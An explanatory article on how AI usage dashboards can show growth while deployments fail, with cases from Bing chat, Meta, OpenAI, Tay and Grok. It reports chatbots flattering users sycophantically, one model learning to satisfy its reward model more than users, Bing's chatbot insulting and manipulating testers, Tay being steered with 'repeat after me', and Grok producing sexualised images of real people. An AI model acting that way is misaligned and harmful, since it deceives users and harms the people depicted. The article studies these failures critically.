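# How usage metrics can rise while an AI deployment is going wrong

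## What usage dashboards count and how launches are judged

Companies that run AI products, such as chatbots and search assistants, track them on dashboards, which show how many people use the product, how much they use it and how they rate it. A headline metric is one of these measures that a company uses to judge success, and it can look good while the product fails some users. In February 2023 Microsoft gave a group of testers a new chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. Its report on the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, put positive ratings of the AI-written answers at 71%. Within days of that week, the chatbot had insulted users, lied to them and emotionally manipulated them, according to The Verge's *Microsoft limits Bing chat to five replies* (2023). Both accounts can be true, because the 71% covered answers to searches, and Microsoft traced the replies in the wrong tone to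 chats of 15 or more questions.

### The standard counts

Few companies publish their internal dashboards, so most public usage numbers are ones a company chose to release. The table gives the usual definitions, but each company decides the details, such as what makes a user "active".

| Metric | Numerator | Denominator | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly active users | Distinct accounts or devices that used the product at least once in the day or week | None: it is a plain count | People who tried the product earlier and left |
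| Messages per user | Messages sent in a period | Users active in that period | People who stopped using it |
| Session length | Minutes or turns between a visit's first and last action | Number of visits | People who did not visit; frequent visitors count many times |
| Day-N retention | People who started on a given day and used the product again N days later | Everyone who started on that day | People who started on other days |
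| Thumbs-up rate | Positive ratings | All ratings | Everyone who rated nothing |
| App-store rank | None: it is a position in a chart, which depends heavily on recent downloads | None: the comparison is with other apps | People who use the website, and those who deleted the app |

OpenAI's ChatGPT has the best-known active-user count. The company reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, more than 1 billion active users by July (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), and more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026). Monthly counts are more common than weekly ones, according to Mobile Dev Memo's analyst note *The WAU effect*. OpenAI cautions that someone who has two accounts, or who uses two devices without logging in, may be counted twice (Orland, 2025, *What do people actually use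 ChatGPT for?*).

Calculating messages per user requires message and user counts from the same period. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* cites company data showing that about 700 million weekly users sent over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. That is an average of roughly 25 messages a week per weekly user, but it combines people who asked one question with people who typed all day. Total messages can also rise when nobody's habits change. Orland notes that for three months from June 2025, established users sent messages at a flat rate, and people who had joined since April accounted for all the growth.

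Companies often publish several of these figures together, each measuring something different. A month into the Bing preview, Microsoft's *The New Bing and Edge* reported that about a third of daily preview users used chat each day, that there were roughly three chats per session, and that testers had held more than 45 million chats in all. The first figure is a share of users, the second an average per session and the third a running total, so a reader cannot work out from them how many chats a typical person had.

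Retention, the share of users who come back after a set time, is easier to compute than to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people install an app on a Monday and 200 of them open it the following Monday. Day-7 retention is 20%, whether the other 800 got what they needed on the first day or gave up.

The thumbs-up rate leaves out the most. Microsoft's first-week post reported a 71% thumbs-up rate without the number of ratings. If people rated one answer in a hundred, 0.71% of answers got a thumbs-up, 0.29% got a thumbs-down and 99% got no rating. The rate can also rise without the answers getting better. If there are 70 positive and 30 negative ratings, and half of the dissatisfied raters leave, the negative ratings fall to 15 and the rate rises from 70% to about 82%.

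Any fraction carries this risk, and experienced analysts look at its numerator and denominator separately. In *A Dirty Dozen*, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) describe a test at Microsoft in which the MSN home page moved a block of links higher up. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but the page displayed it 200% more often, so the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%. The change was good and revenue went up, even though the lower share looked like a bad result. They advise showing the numerator and denominator next to every ratio.

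Meta has published an unusually exact pair of headline metrics, for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, call them engagement breadth and engagement depth (engagement being how often, how long or how intensively people use a product). Let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if user $i$ engaged in period $d$ of the test and 0 if not, and let $S_i$ be that user's total engagement over the whole test. For a group of $n$ users and $D$ periods:

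$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} Y_{i,d}\right), \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

Breadth's denominator includes everyone, even people who never came back, while depth is averaged only over people who are still active. Suppose that in a group of 100, half send ten messages each and half send two, so depth, measured in messages, is 6. If a new model drives away all the light users, depth rises to 10 although nobody is sending more messages. Breadth would fall at the same time, so tracking both is much safer than tracking depth alone.

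### From training to release

Chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, and companies update these models every few weeks or months. Two documents describe in unusual detail how an update reaches the public. Meta's paper follows 15 versions of one model. OpenAI wrote *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered its users. The two companies' processes differ in detail but follow much the same order.

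Engineers take a model that has already learned from text and show it examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. A reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer, does much of the scoring. User behaviour already plays a part at this stage, well before any launch. OpenAI says that when it chooses reward signals, it considers whether users like an answer, along with correctness and safety. At Meta, the main signal came from trained annotators who compared responses, but Nie and colleagues also built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. They used both predictions to select responses for further training.

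Next comes offline evaluation, in which the team runs the candidate model on prepared prompts, without live users. OpenAI tests mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and treats the results as a proxy for usefulness. Meta added human side-by-side comparisons and measures of faults such as needless refusals and a preachy tone. It also recorded how often its reward models scored the new version higher than the old one.

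**Expert testing.** Staff then talk to the model at length and form a judgement without counting anything. OpenAI informally calls this "vibe checks". This stage also includes safety tests, which can block a release. Meta deploys only models that pass an automated safety evaluation and a review by red-teamers, people who try to provoke bad output. At OpenAI, as of spring 2025, the blocking tests dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help.

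**A/B test.** Usage metrics become the main measure at this stage. An A/B test assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares their behaviour. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike, so if their behaviour differs by more than chance would explain, the new version is the likely cause. Meta typically gave each version 10% of traffic for a week and used the percentage changes in breadth and depth as its primary indicators of success. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired responses, and usage patterns. Many teams add guardrail metrics, which must not get much worse even if the headline metric improves. Page-loading time is a common one for websites.

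**Staged rollout and monitoring.** If the test goes well, the company releases the update to a growing share of users, ideally checking before each increase. It watches the same live counts, along with complaints and ratings, and can return everyone to the previous version if something looks wrong.

User approval can enter this path twice, as a training signal and again as the test of whether the training worked. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in an A/B test that counts them, so the test is a weaker check than it appears. In Meta's version, Nie and colleagues state that the goal of the whole cycle is to improve engagement breadth and depth, with safety as a separate condition that each model has to pass.

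### Why companies rely on these counts

Dashboards count usage because it is easy to measure. Servers log every message and visit anyway, so a usage metric covers all users and is ready within hours. But someone competent has to check whether an answer was correct, and finding out whether a chatbot left a person better off may mean following that person for months.

Launch decisions usually can't wait for long-term results. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a standard textbook on online experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) advise companies to agree on one overall criterion that can be measured in a week or two and predicts their long-term goals, such as the number of days each user is active. They warn that a careless choice does damage. A company that judged its search engine by revenue alone might fill the pages with advertisements, so Bing weighs revenue against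 measures of user experience, including the number of sessions per user.

There is a good case for judging launches by usage counts, because opinion inside a company is a weak guide to which ideas will work. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, and that on some measures the success rate at Bing and Google was 10–20%. One proposal for longer advertisement headlines on Bing sat in a queue for more than six months because nobody expected much from it. When a developer tested it, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, with no significant harm to the main measures of user experience.

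People also abandon many bad products, and usage counts then fall. In offline tests of the twelfth version of Meta's character model, the reward model preferred it to its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts drawn from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts drawn from internal traffic. Successful versions had scored between 50% and 65% on user traffic. In the live A/B test, breadth barely moved (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to satisfy the reward model more than the users. The gap between the two offline scores suggested this, and the A/B test confirmed it. Nie and colleagues have since treated a reward-model preference above 65%, or a wide gap between the two scores, as a warning. But the test caught this model because people used it less, and it would have passed a harmful model that people used more.

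Some companies have tried to choose better metrics. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks because less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as evidence of usefulness. That seems better than counting minutes, but it still measures behaviour, and people return to products for many reasons.

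These numbers influence decisions. Two weeks after Bing's chatbot appeared, Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023) announced that more than a million people had come off the waiting list, "based on strong and positive product feedback and engagement". It cited the 71% figure again.

### When a rising count and a failure coincide

"Going wrong" here covers wrong answers, abusive output, harm to users or third parties, and unmet needs. Third parties are the hardest to see from a dashboard. If someone uses the product to humiliate another person, the victim may never have opened it and so isn't counted in any of the dashboard's metrics.

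It helps to compare the count $M_1$ that a product reaches with the failure and the count $M_0$ that it would have reached without it.

Sometimes the failure itself raises the message count. If a chatbot misunderstands a question and the user asks again, the repeated question adds to the count. Whoever fixes the fault will see the count fall and will have to explain to colleagues that the drop reflects an improvement.

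In other cases, the count rises for an unrelated reason. If a product gains 10% more users by opening in a new country and loses 3% to bad answers, the dashboard shows growth of about 7%. Here $M_1$ is lower than $M_0$, but nobody sees $M_0$. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a related problem in data on Office 365, Microsoft's subscription software. Customers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users encounter more of them and also have more reason to keep paying.

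In other cases, the count stays about the same ($M_1 \approx M_0$). For example, a user who believes a wrong answer about a medicine may send one message and give a thumbs-up, just like a user who got the right answer.

An A/B test can show whether a failure is raising the usage count or the count is growing for another reason, such as expansion into a new country, provided that the old version lacks the failure. The expansion affects both groups, but only the group using the new version has the failure. If the failure doesn't change the count, the count will look the same in both groups however long the test runs.

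These patterns have several causes. A scandal publicises a product and attracts curious new users. Poor answers make people ask again. Training on approval can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of truth or their interests, and those users rate it well. People sometimes enjoy behaviour that harms them and come back to it. An average over millions of conversations barely changes when a few go terribly wrong. Growth and retention figures mostly reflect new users and those who stayed, after many of the people the product failed have left.

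## When a public failure attracts more users

When a chatbot that replies in public posts something shocking, people share the post, and some of those who see it visit the account to check whether the story is true. Some follow it to watch what happens next. Others ask for something equally shocking, and if the chatbot produces it, they have a new post to share. These people add to the product's counts of followers, messages and downloads, whether they admire it, are laughing at it or want to use it to humiliate someone.

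Simple arithmetic shows when this loop grows. Suppose each shocking post reaches $v$ people who are new to the story, a fraction $p$ of them ask the chatbot for something similar, and each of those gets $q$ shocking posts out of it. One post then leads, on average, to

$$R = v \times p \times q$$

further posts. If a post reaches 200 new people, 1% of them join in and each gets 1.5 posts, then $R = 3$ and each round is three times the size of the last. When $R$ is below 1 the loop dies out, as it eventually must once everyone has heard the story. A company can lower $v$ by making replies private, $p$ by restricting who may use the feature, and $q$ by making the system refuse. Followers and downloads can keep climbing even after the shocking posts stop, because onlookers don't need to ask for anything.

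### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated an American aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It had high hopes for Tay because some 40 million people were using XiaoIce, a similar bot in China. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's apology after the launch failed, explains that the company had filtered and stress-tested Tay and then wanted a much larger group to talk to it, because Microsoft expected more interaction to improve the bot. Messages to Tay were therefore both a measure of success and material for it to learn from.

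Microsoft's internal dashboard for Tay is not public, so the figures below are outside counts from MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), The Guardian's *Microsoft’s racist chatbot returns with drug-smoking Twitter meltdown* (2016) and Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), an academic study of how people reacted to the bot.

| Date in 2016 | Event | Followers | Tweets by Tay |
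|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Tay posts its first tweet | | |
| 24 March | Microsoft takes Tay offline after about 16 hours | More than 50,000 | More than 96,000 |
| 30 March | Tay returns by accident and goes offline again | More than 210,000 | |
| End of April | Tay is still offline | 189,000 | About 93,000 |

Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, about 100 a minute. Its first day was excellent if judged only by usage, but in that time Tay praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and abused women.

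Much of this took no skill to provoke. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) describes how Tay would post whatever a user wrote after telling it to "repeat after me". People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots of their results along with the method. In terms of the loop, a screenshot raised $v$ by showing the story to new people, and the instructions raised $p$ and $q$. Tay also made remarks that nobody had dictated, such as bringing up Hitler when asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist.

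Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" but accepted full responsibility for missing the weakness. Those people would presumably have appeared on its dashboard as very active users, because they sent many messages, got replies and came back for more, just as enthusiasts do.

The best evidence about onlookers comes from the following week, when Tay was offline from 24 to 30 March and its following roughly quadrupled. The early count of 50,000 appeared alongside a tweet total close to Tay's final one, so most of the new followers must have arrived around or after the shutdown. They could read news about Tay but could not talk to it. Visibrain's *How Twitter reacted to Microsoft’s racist chatbot disaster* (2016) counted 133,160 tweets about the incident between Wednesday morning and Friday afternoon, more than Tay itself had posted. The count is Visibrain's own, and the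 company sells media monitoring. The five most-shared links all led to news outlets, and users reposted screenshots of tweets that Microsoft had deleted.

On 30 March, Microsoft put Tay back online by mistake during testing (Meyer, 2016, *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*). The bot got stuck in a loop, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Each repetition added to the tweet count, and the tweets flooded its followers' feeds. Tay had four times as many followers as on its first day, most of them attracted by the first failure. Microsoft then made the account private. By the end of April, about a tenth of the followers had gone.

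These counts don't show how many followers were curious, hostile or pleased. Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two broad attitudes. Some people saw Tay as a victim of humanity's bad side, and others saw it as a threat. Neither attitude shows customer satisfaction, but the researchers chose tweets that discussed Tay's behaviour, so they would have missed anyone who simply liked chatting to it.

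Tay's history also supports the idea that the loop needs a public audience. Neff and Nagy point out that closely related technology worked well on Chinese social networks, which are less public. *TayTweets with Trolls*, a student analysis from Harvard, argues that Twitter gave trolls a public reward that private conversations would have denied them. The comparison with China is imperfect, since China and the United States differ in much more than the privacy of their social networks. Ten years later, a much larger case arose on the same platform, which by then had a new name and a new owner.

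### Grok's image editing, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X, formerly Twitter, when this episode began. Grok has its own app and website, and an account on X that users can tag in a post to get a public reply. In 2025 it ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's chart of free apps.

Most of what the public knows about xAI's internal aims comes from former employees and documents in a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Two people told the reporters that from May 2025 Musk repeatedly championed a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measured in fine detail how long people spent talking with the chatbot. xAI also released AI companions with instructions to hold the user's attention, such as by asking a fun question whenever the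 conversation stalled (experiments on attachment to chatbots help explain why that can work). In the same period, it loosened its limits on sexual material.

Total time spent is a more sensitive metric than the number of users, because it changes when people stay longer as well as when more people come. But it counts time spent asking for homework help the same as time spent asking for a nude image of a classmate. Someone who keeps rewording a request until the picture is degrading enough adds more to the total than someone who gets a good answer and leaves.

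Two people told the Post that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. X's usual defence against child sexual abuse material was to compare uploads with a database of known illegal images, which would not include a newly edited picture. From spring 2025 onwards, one person who worked with the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post complaining about the practice got more than 27 million views, which would have looked like success to anyone counting only views.

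In December 2025 xAI merged its editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could have Grok alter a picture in public. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before. The count comes from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X.

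Two groups estimated how many of these images were sexualised. The Times ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand. It concluded that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, most likely sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X, covered a slightly longer period, 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualised and extrapolated to about 3 million out of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

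Chance explains little of the gap between 41% and 65%. With a sample of 20,000, the sampling error on the Center's figure is under one percentage point either way. The Center included men and children as well as women and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the Times meant its estimate to be conservative. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh examined 24 hours of Grok's posts in early January and found about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. For comparison, the Times estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour and the Center's at about 11,400.

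The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 pictures in its sample. Sampling error means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. Even the bottom of that range is more than 1,700 images a day.

### What the company and its owner said

Musk and X's managers talked about growth while this was happening. Early in January Grok reached the top of app-store charts in several regions, and Musk posted, "Grok now hitting #1 on the App Store in one country after another!" He also wrote that heavy usage growth was slowing Grok's responses and that xAI was adding computers. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in X's history, but he did not mention the images. The same day, Britain's top technology official demanded that X take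 urgent action over the images, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026).

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That doesn't contradict the Center's estimate, because a child in a sexual pose or revealing clothing counts as sexualised without being naked. He also said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that when "adversarial hacking" of prompts has an unexpected result, xAI fixes the bug immediately. This fits the evidence less well, because users got their pictures with requests as plain as "put her in a bikini", and the failure made up 41% of output, which is too much to be an occasional bug.

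According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X warned through its Safety account that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. X later said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither xAI nor X answered questions from the Times and the Post.

X restricted Grok's image creation in stages. On 8 January it limited image creation through Grok's account to people who paid for certain premium features, which reduced $p$, the share of people who could join in, and significantly cut the number of images. Critics objected that X was charging for the abuse. In mid-January X stopped the account from producing pictures of real people in bikinis and similar clothing, which reduced $q$, what participants could get. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored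 most bikini requests but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. These restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. On 15 January, testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) could still get revealing images of real people from a free account.

Regulators acted much more slowly than usage grew. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). California's attorney general and authorities in India and Malaysia also began inquiries, and some governments blocked Grok. The European Commission opened its case in late January and had reached no outcome by 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reviewed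 it. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, but none of the three annual reports X had filed assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the same week as the review.

Vergnolle also cites a March 2026 report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. No court has to accept this suspicion, but it shows that prosecutors, too, think a scandal of this kind could make a company look more successful.

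### How much of the growth came from the failure

Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower quoted by Siddiqui and colleagues. The app also entered the top ten of Apple's free chart. The comparison doesn't establish that the scandal raised downloads by 72%.

Several other things changed between the two periods. xAI had added the editing tools to X, Musk was promoting a new model, and the season was different, with new phones and holidays in between. People could also make the images that caused the outcry on X, without the app. Some people probably downloaded Grok after reading about the scandal. Others may have moved to the app after 8 January because X had begun to charge for what the app still allowed. In that case, a restriction meant to reduce the harm would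 have raised the download count. These explanations can't be separated using a 19-day average, but daily figures would help. A jump on 31 December would suggest that the images or Musk's posts were responsible, and a jump on 9 January would suggest the new restriction was.

The record Bier reported is even weaker evidence. He gave no figures and didn't define engagement, and any big news story in those four days would also have brought people to X.

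The image counts are more informative, because they show what people were using the tool for. On the Times figures, if none of the 311,762 earlier images sexualised women, such images made up 44% of the increase. If all of them did, which is very unlikely, the share is still 36%. The Center's broader definition would give 62% to 70%. So at least a third of the growth in images, and perhaps two-thirds, came from the failure itself. The count Grok reached ($M_1$) was clearly higher than the count it would have reached with working safeguards ($M_0$), unless nearly everyone who was refused would have asked for some other picture instead.

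The rest of the growth is harder to explain. Even without the sexualised images, Grok posted between 1.5 and 2.6 million pictures in nine days, five to eight times the earlier total. Some of these probably came from people who liked the new feature and some from people who had heard about the scandal and tried something harmless, but the counts don't distinguish between the two groups.

A/B tests are a poor way to measure how much a scandal raises usage. Suppose X had given the editing feature to a random half of its users. The pictures would still have appeared in everybody's feeds, and both halves would have spent time looking at them, arguing about them and reporting them. People drawn to X by the news would also have ended up in both groups. The test would have shown little difference in time spent on X, even if the scandal had raised it a great deal. xAI could have learned more by checking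 what new accounts first asked Grok for and whether they were still using it for anything else a month later.

### The harmful share of output

A company can't stop onlookers from raising its usage counts, but it can report the harmful share of output alongside them. This share is the number of harmful outputs in a period divided by all outputs in that period. This table shows it next to the numbers that made January look like a success.

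| Measure | Reading | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Daily downloads of the Grok app, 1–19 January | Up 72% on December | Sensor Tower, an outside firm |
| Place in Apple's chart of free apps | Top ten, from dozens of places below ChatGPT | Apple's public chart |
| Engagement on X over four days | Highest ever | X, without figures |
| Images posted by Grok in nine days | 4.4 million, up from 311,762 | Tweet Binder, an outside firm |
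| Share of images sexualising women | At least 41% | Conger and colleagues |
| Share of images sexualising anyone | 65% | The Center for Countering Digital Hate |
| Share of images sexualising children | 0.5%, or about 1 in 200 | The Center for Countering Digital Hate |

Someone who saw only the first four rows would order more computers, as Musk did, but seeing the other three as well would lead them to switch the feature off.

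The share needs to be read alongside the total number of images. If 41% of Grok's images had also sexualised women in late December, the share would have stayed the same while the number of such images rose from about 128,000 to 1.8 million in nine days. The share can fall while the harm grows if enough newcomers ask for harmless images. Nobody has published the share for the weeks before 31 December, so it isn't clear whether the tool attracted a different kind of user or just far more users.

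Even if a team had subtracted the harmful images from the total, the feature would still have looked successful, because the number of other images grew at least fivefold (see the figures above). The share of harmful images works better as a guardrail metric, with a limit at which the company switches the feature off.

"Sexualised" is also only an approximation of "harmful". Neither estimate shows whether the person pictured had agreed to the image, and some users were editing photos of themselves. Both estimates also leave out cruelty that isn't sexual, such as an image of the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, on fire. They cover only what Grok posted on X, not what people made privately in the app. A company would have to write its own definition of "harmful" and have people check a sample against it.

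That sample could be small. If 41% of the images sexualised women, reviewers who looked at 100 random images on 1 January would almost certainly have found between 30 and 52 that did. The review would have taken an hour or two, and it would have been enough to show the problem a week before X imposed its first limit. Images of children would have been easier to miss. At a rate of 1 in 200, a sample of 100 would contain none about 60% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would contain none less than 1% of the time.

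## When worse answers produce more messages

Grok's counts rose because its failure attracted newcomers. A product can also gain messages without publicity, when it fails existing users and they try again. Someone asking how to cancel a phone contract may send three messages where a good assistant would have needed one, because the first answer is for the wrong company and the second is incomplete.

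Repeat business of this kind is called failure demand, a term from John Seddon, an occupational psychologist who studied calls to call centres. He defined it as demand that arises because an organisation didn't do what a customer needed, or did it badly. The Open University's *Is some demand unnecessary?* quotes this definition and adds that unhappy customers reporting a problem can account for up to 80% of a service centre's calls. *Failure Demand in action* (2021) quotes Seddon's fuller wording, which says that these customers return with further demands and use up the organisation's resources needlessly. A call-centre manager has to pay for these calls and so has a reason to look for their cause, but in a consumer app the same repeated requests look like growth.

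### The Bing search bug

Microsoft measured this effect by accident in Bing, years before Bing had a chatbot. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe an A/B test in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. All six authors worked at Microsoft, so these are the company's own figures. Bing's top executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and the bug appeared to help with both.

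The extra queries came from people who didn't find what they wanted and searched again. The extra revenue came partly from these searches and partly from more clicks on advertisements, which became relatively more useful when the bug spoiled the ordinary results beside them. If every query had earned the same as before, 10% more queries would have brought in 10% more revenue. Revenue rose 30%, so each query earned about 18% more (1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18). By this rough estimate, the clicks on advertisements probably contributed more than the additional searching.

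If someone entered exactly the same query twice in a row within half an hour, Bing counted it as one distinct query. If they changed even one word, Bing counted two, and most people change a word when the first results are bad.

The experiment was sound. Random assignment worked, and the bug did raise both numbers, but higher numbers didn't mean success for users. Kohavi and colleagues point out that a company that treated those numbers as measures of success would deliberately make its search results worse. They compare the effect to a shop raising its prices, which increases revenue for a while, until customers go elsewhere.

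To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{distinct queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session starts with a query and ends when the person has done nothing on the search engine for 30 minutes.

The first term isn't useful for judging the result of an A/B test, because whoever designs the test decides how many users go into each group. (If the group sizes differ greatly from the plan, there is probably a bug.) The second term, sessions per user, should rise because satisfied people come back more often, so Kohavi and colleagues made it a key part of Bing's criterion for judging experiments. The third term, queries per session, should fall as long as people still finish what they came to do. Ideally Bing would have counted queries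 per task, but it is hard to tell from a log where one task ends and the next begins, so it used sessions instead.

The condition about finishing matters because queries per session also falls when people give up after one bad page. Of the three terms, only sessions per user can change in an experiment and have a fairly clear meaning when it does.

Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. After a bug, the same user has 9.5 sessions with 2.32 queries in each, or about 22 in total. Total queries have risen by about 10%, although the user is already coming back less often.

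Bing later used user engagement measures as guardrail metrics when it tested ways to raise revenue. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) describes a test of advertisements with extra links to parts of the advertiser's site. The first version earned more but made the engagement measures worse, probably because the links took up space on the page. The team then showed fewer advertisements per query, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year more with no net effect on users. By then Bing also had software that automatically shut down experiments that seriously harmed key metrics. If queries and revenue had been the only key metrics, that software would not have stopped the search bug.

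Sessions per user is an imperfect metric, since people also return to products that harm them. But it would have reflected the bug's effects far better than queries or revenue.

### Messages against solved tasks

The same split works for an AI assistant, with tasks in place of sessions. In an invented example, an assistant with 1,000 users gets a new version that gives worse answers. Users start slightly fewer tasks (3.8 each instead of 4.0), but each task takes 2.5 messages instead of 2.0, and the share of tasks that succeed drops from 90% to 75%.

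Solved tasks fall 21%, from 3,600 to 2,850, and failed tasks more than double, from 400 to 950. Messages rise 19%, from 8,000 to 9,500, so a team that watches only messages would launch the new version.

A simple model shows when bad answers will increase the message count and when they won't. Let $s$ be the chance that a message gets the person what they need, and $g$ the chance that they give up after a message that doesn't. Each message then ends the task with probability $s + (1-s)g$, so the average number of messages per task and the share of tasks solved are

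$$M = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)g}, \qquad P = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)g}.$$

Dividing $P$ by $M$ gives $s$, the chance that any one message succeeds. In the example, $s$ fell from 0.90 ÷ 2.0 = 45% with the old version to 0.75 ÷ 2.5 = 30% with the new one. The chance of giving up after a failed message rose from about 9% to 14%. Because these users still usually try again after a failure, more failures lead to more messages.

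Now suppose the answers are just as bad but people are less patient, and 30% give up after each failure. The last column of the table shows what happens.

| | Old version | New version | New version, impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks started | 4,000 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Messages per task | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.96 |
| Total messages | 8,000 | 9,500 | about 7,450 |
| Share of tasks solved | 90% | 75% | 59% |
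| Solved tasks | 3,600 | 2,850 | about 2,240 |
| Messages per solved task | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With impatient users, messages per task are almost the same as before the bad update, although four tasks in ten now fail. Anyone who had learned from Bing to watch for a rise in this number would miss the problem. Neither a rise nor a steady number is informative without a count of how many tasks succeeded.

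Messages per solved task is a better metric. In this model it equals $1/s$, so it depends on the quality of the answers and not on how patient people are. With the new version, it rises from 2.2 to 3.3 in both columns.

The model assumes that every message has the same chance of success, which isn't true of real conversations. Two people planning a wedding might happily send an assistant 40 messages. If an assistant improves and people bring it harder work, messages per solved task will rise for a good reason. Comparisons of this metric are safest between randomly assigned groups or within one kind of task.

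### Customers who stop asking

In customer service the incentive is the opposite. Every conversation with staff costs money, so a company that puts a bot in front of its staff usually wants fewer contacts to reach them. It may track containment, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person, or deflection, the number of contacts that the bot keeps away from staff. In the model, repeat calls fall whether the company raises $s$ by answering better or raises $g$ by wearing people out.

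Suppose 1,000 people contact a bank's chatbot and 150 of them reach a person. Containment is 85%. Of the other 850, perhaps 600 got what they needed, 100 closed the chat and phoned the next day, and 150 gave up. The bot solved 60% of the problems. The 100 phone calls look like new demand on another team's dashboard. If the bank then hides the button for reaching a person, containment will rise without the bot solving anything more.

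**Commonwealth Bank of Australia**, the country's largest bank, put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist where necessary, and the bank said automating simple queries left staff free for complex ones. In late July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs. ITPro reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

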